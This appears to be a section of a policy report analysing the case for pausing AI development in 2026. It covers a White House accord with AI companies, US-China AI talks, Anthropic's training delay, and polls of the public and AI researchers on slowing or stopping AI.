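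Trump responded to the summer's safety failures with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised that day not to "stifle" the technology.

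Amodei signed the agreement but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. It did spread one of Amodei's ideas. He had committed Anthropic alone to embedded evaluators, and less than three weeks later all six signatories had endorsed some form of outside evaluation. The employees had asked for a mechanism that could slow development, but nothing in Basu's account of the terms would slow training. The government instead promised them better auditing, and a company that broke the terms would face little beyond embarrassment.

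This may change, since Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and calls for new restrictions are growing. Amodei has outlined a law that would let the government block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects officials to struggle with it, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature to prevent disputes over their decisions.

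### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

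The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. A hotline and an unwritten understanding about weapons are useful, and arms-control talks have often started with less, but they are still far from a limit on training.

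The Chinese response to calls for a slowdown has been hostile. Beijing first dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script, and Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown in December. This supports the view that rivals won't agree, but agreement also depends on the terms. Amodei wants coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls, so a slowdown on his terms would preserve the American advantage in chips. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over similar terms. Suspicion at Fudan about the timing of Anthropic's June appeal suggests that some Chinese experts also doubt the motives of the companies that want a slowdown.

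Lifland and the AI Futures Project instead recommend that the United States first pause AI research, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was clearly going to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks domestic rules can't be enough, because building superintelligence with confidence would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

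No one has tried this, so nobody knows how China would respond. If the pause is short, the risk is smaller than Schmidt's warning implies, because a follower needs months to catch up and an American government could end the pause at any time. The risk is larger if Chinese negotiators expect that they can stall while the Americans stay paused.

Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That answer supports a slowdown of months, but not one of several years. If the "other ways" are the export controls that China resents, using them also makes a joint agreement harder.

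### What the conduct says about "cannot pause"

Inevitability fits this history worst of the five readings. People at two leading companies decided to stop training runs worth a great deal of money, and officials briefly took two products off the market.

The claim that stopping alone achieves nothing has more support. Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by days, according to Lifland, and Google's researchers kept speeding up. Yet Anthropic was still at the forefront in late November after losing several weeks of training in the summer, so a leader can stop briefly without losing its place. Neither fact is much evidence about the effects of a stop of six months or more, which no frontier developer has tried.

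Companies and countries have responded differently to the idea of stopping together. The heads of several American developers have publicly asked for common limits. That would be odd if each preferred to race whatever the others did, but it makes sense if they are in a trust game or know that their request will fail. A government could find out which explanation is right by offering binding limits and seeing who lobbies against them. Washington has not made its companies that offer, and China has heard about a slowdown mostly from an American executive who also wants to restrict its access to chips.

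Verification made the most practical progress in 2026. METR staff have worked inside Anthropic, and six large companies have accepted outside evaluation in principle. These arrangements are all voluntary and American. The public still had to take Anthropic's word for its delay, and a company's word would not satisfy a rival government deciding whether to hold back its own training runs.

None of these episodes lasted long enough to reveal much about the harm a pause might do. Customers lost two Anthropic models for 19 days and otherwise kept the systems they had. A long delay could do much more harm. Amodei forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10years, and if he is right, postponing those cures by a year would mean a great many more deaths. He also says researchers need at least a year to reduce the danger greatly. He has accepted that tradeoff in principle, and his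 company has given up six weeks so far.

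## What workers, the public and AI researchers say they want

In 2026, executives and officials made nearly all the decisions about how fast to develop AI, but voters can replace officials, and staff can leave companies. When polled, many people say they use AI and find it useful, but also that they fear it and want it slowed or stopped.

### How far the answers overlap

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults about their use and views of AI, conducted in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one every day. About six in ten users said chatbots helped their productivity. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2%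 thought it was advancing too slowly.

Pollsters seldom publish how many people gave a particular combination of answers, but the minimum can be worked out from the totals for each answer. In Pew's survey, 49% of adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is moving too fast. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults belong to both groups. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans have used AI and 58% have little or no trust in it, so at least 21% have used AI despite having little or no trust in it.

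In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US national poll released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. These figures imply that at least half of respondents were concerned about human survival and also wanted companies to slow down or stop.

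In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 27% said they had never used AI tools, so about 73% had. If that still held in September, at least 23% of Americans had used AI, feared for human survival and wanted a slowdown or a stop. If using AI is unrelated to the other two answers, the share is between 37% and 53%. These figures count anyone who has tried a chatbot once as a user, so they don't show how many enthusiasts want a slowdown.

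Using AI doesn't seem to make people less afraid of it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but Pew found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. These figures cover whole age groups, so they can't prove that the young people who use AI are the ones who fear it, and the fall in hiring gives young people another reason to worry. Still, it is hard to argue that people fear AI mainly because they haven't tried it.

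### What people are afraid of

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A pause in training would do little to stop criminals from misusing existing models, so some of this worry is a reason to regulate current products instead.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. The answers are probably better evidence of alarm than of considered forecasts, because people who were almost certain that AI *would* destroy humanity might be expected to change their lives considerably, and few seem to have done so.

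Answer options also affect how pessimistic the public looks. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 53% said harm and 34% said good. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people with mixed feelings will pick a side if they have to.

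### Workers

In a Pew survey, 38% of employed Americans said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Gallup found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Among those aged 45 to 59, the share rose from 75% to 84%.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He imagines driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Learning to write better prompts would not help him much, because his job is mostly one task, and economic theory suggests that employers have most reason to automate jobs of that kind.

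Pressure to use AI is harder to measure than use itself. Many Danish employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, but encouragement ranges from an optional course to a target that affects promotion. A worker can also feel pressure from colleagues who use AI, even if the employer says nothing. Someone who fears being replaced also has a strong reason to learn AI. High use at work is therefore poor evidence that workers welcome it.

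### The Statement on Superintelligence and the 64% figure

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Steve Wozniak and two of the most eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

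The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this, which matters because the institute was campaigning for the ban. But the condition makes the statement easy to accept, and people who agree with it may still disagree about whether to stop anything now. Even Altman, who is trying to build superintelligence, has proposed a similar condition for training new models.

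A more direct question produced a similar result. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 adults, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. These views could be consistent, since slow development could follow a pause, but the overlap suggests that people approve of several kinds of caution without choosing between them.

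Most of the sample also expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway. Many Americans therefore seem to accept the claim that AI cannot be paused as a prediction, but still want the government to pause it.

Support was also high for a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters agreed with it in September 2026. The plan defines superintelligence partly by its ability to resist being shut down, which few people would want in any machine. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just over half of voters in October opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

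### How far wording moves the answer

YouGov found in April 2023 that adding arguments to a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development changed support by at most three percentage points. It gave different versions of the question to different groups in the same survey. Support was 58% in the group asked simply whether they would support or oppose the pause, 61% in the group that also read a case for it, and 60% in the group that read arguments on both sides.

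The answer choices seem to matter far more. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked people only whether they favoured a pause, while Quinnipiac University also offered a slowdown. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of China.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
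|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026, from Landymore | Pause development because AI is now advanced enough, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
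| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News, December 2025, from Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

Support for stopping AI development ranges from 30% to 67%. The polls differ in date and sample, but most of the gap probably comes from people who prefer a slowdown but will say yes to a pause when a slowdown isn't offered. About four in five of those who chose "slow down" would have to do this to account for the whole gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. An advocate of a halt who quotes 67% is therefore counting many people who would prefer a slowdown.

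Polls differ on how many people think AI is developing too quickly. In September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults said it was, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An Economist/YouGov poll found 71% in May (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*), while *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) puts the share at half of voters in September. Pew found 63% in February, before the summer's incidents with AI agents, so there is little sign that those incidents turned many more people against the pace of development.

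### Questions that mention China

Voters care about competing with China, but less than about safety. In the September survey that Labow describes, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it mattered little or not at all.

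In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. But in a survey a year earlier, most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

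These polls count against politicians' claim that voters would never forgive them for falling behind. They are weaker evidence about a pause, because respondents chose between strict and loose rules, or between careful and rapid development. They didn't have to accept American companies stopping while Chinese ones carried on. A pollster could test Schmidt's objection by asking half of a sample about a pause that China joins and the other half about one that it ignores. The difference between the two halves would show how much support depends on China's cooperation.

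Many polls that show support for restraint come from campaigners. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members fear losing work to AI, commissioned the poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Polls by Fox News and the Associated Press, which have no such campaign to promote, also show support for restraint.

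### Optimistic and pessimistic countries

People in China are much keener on AI than Americans are. About 84% of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index cited in the Washington Post article *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (2026). In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 62% of people in China thought AI would make their job better. People in other Asian countries except Japan also tended to be optimistic.

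Surveys of China may not reflect public opinion accurately, because online panels there tend to over-represent city dwellers and graduates, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People who are excited about AI products can also want a limit on superintelligence, since they could keep using those products during a pause. The enthusiasm still means that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American leaders do.

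AI has not yet divided voters in Europe and the United States as sharply as many people expected. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why, given that many expect AI to transform labour markets. Weaker polarisation makes it easier for parties to cooperate on a law, but it may also mean that few voters choose a candidate because of AI.

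### AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, run in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

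Scher and colleagues cite the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but only about 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. If 20% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be about 23%. If those who didn't reply were more worried than those who did, it would be higher than 38%. A large sample doesn't rule out such a difference, because inviting more people doesn't change who chooses to answer.

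Survey results can depend heavily on who replies. Before a public event at Harvard about AI's risks to human existence, organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but neither seems likely to explain a gap that big.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at frontier developers were. This may be because developers' staff know more about what is coming,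 or because people who expect explosive progress are more likely to join those companies.

The 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 letter chose to do so, so the letter doesn't show what their colleagues think. A confidential survey of all technical staff at the leading developers, with a high response rate, would be much better evidence of what staff think.

### What opinion can change

Public support removes one obstacle to a pause, the fear that voters would punish a government for trying it, and gives politicians a reason to act. Besides the plan from Sanders and Casar, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, although bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's backing.

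In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But Labow reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Quinnipiac University also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so most people do not want the self-policing that Trump praised in September.

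Public support in the United States can make an American promise to pause AI development more believable to China. China's leaders have to judge whether the United States would keep an agreement, and a pause backed by both parties would be more likely to survive a change of president. But American opinion can't make China accept the terms, and China's leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

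People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast can consistently keep using it, because one person giving it up would achieve little. Defenders of the cannot-pause claim may point to this continued use, but it is compatible with wanting a slowdown that applies to everyone.

People's use of chatbots suggests what they would be unwilling to give up. Withdrawing existing chatbots would affect half of American adults, but most users would lose nothing immediately from a pause that left those chatbots running. The 86% who accept slower development in return for safety standards have not been told what they might lose. Their support might fall if the question included a specific loss, such as a year's delay to a cancer treatment or a drop in their pension savings.
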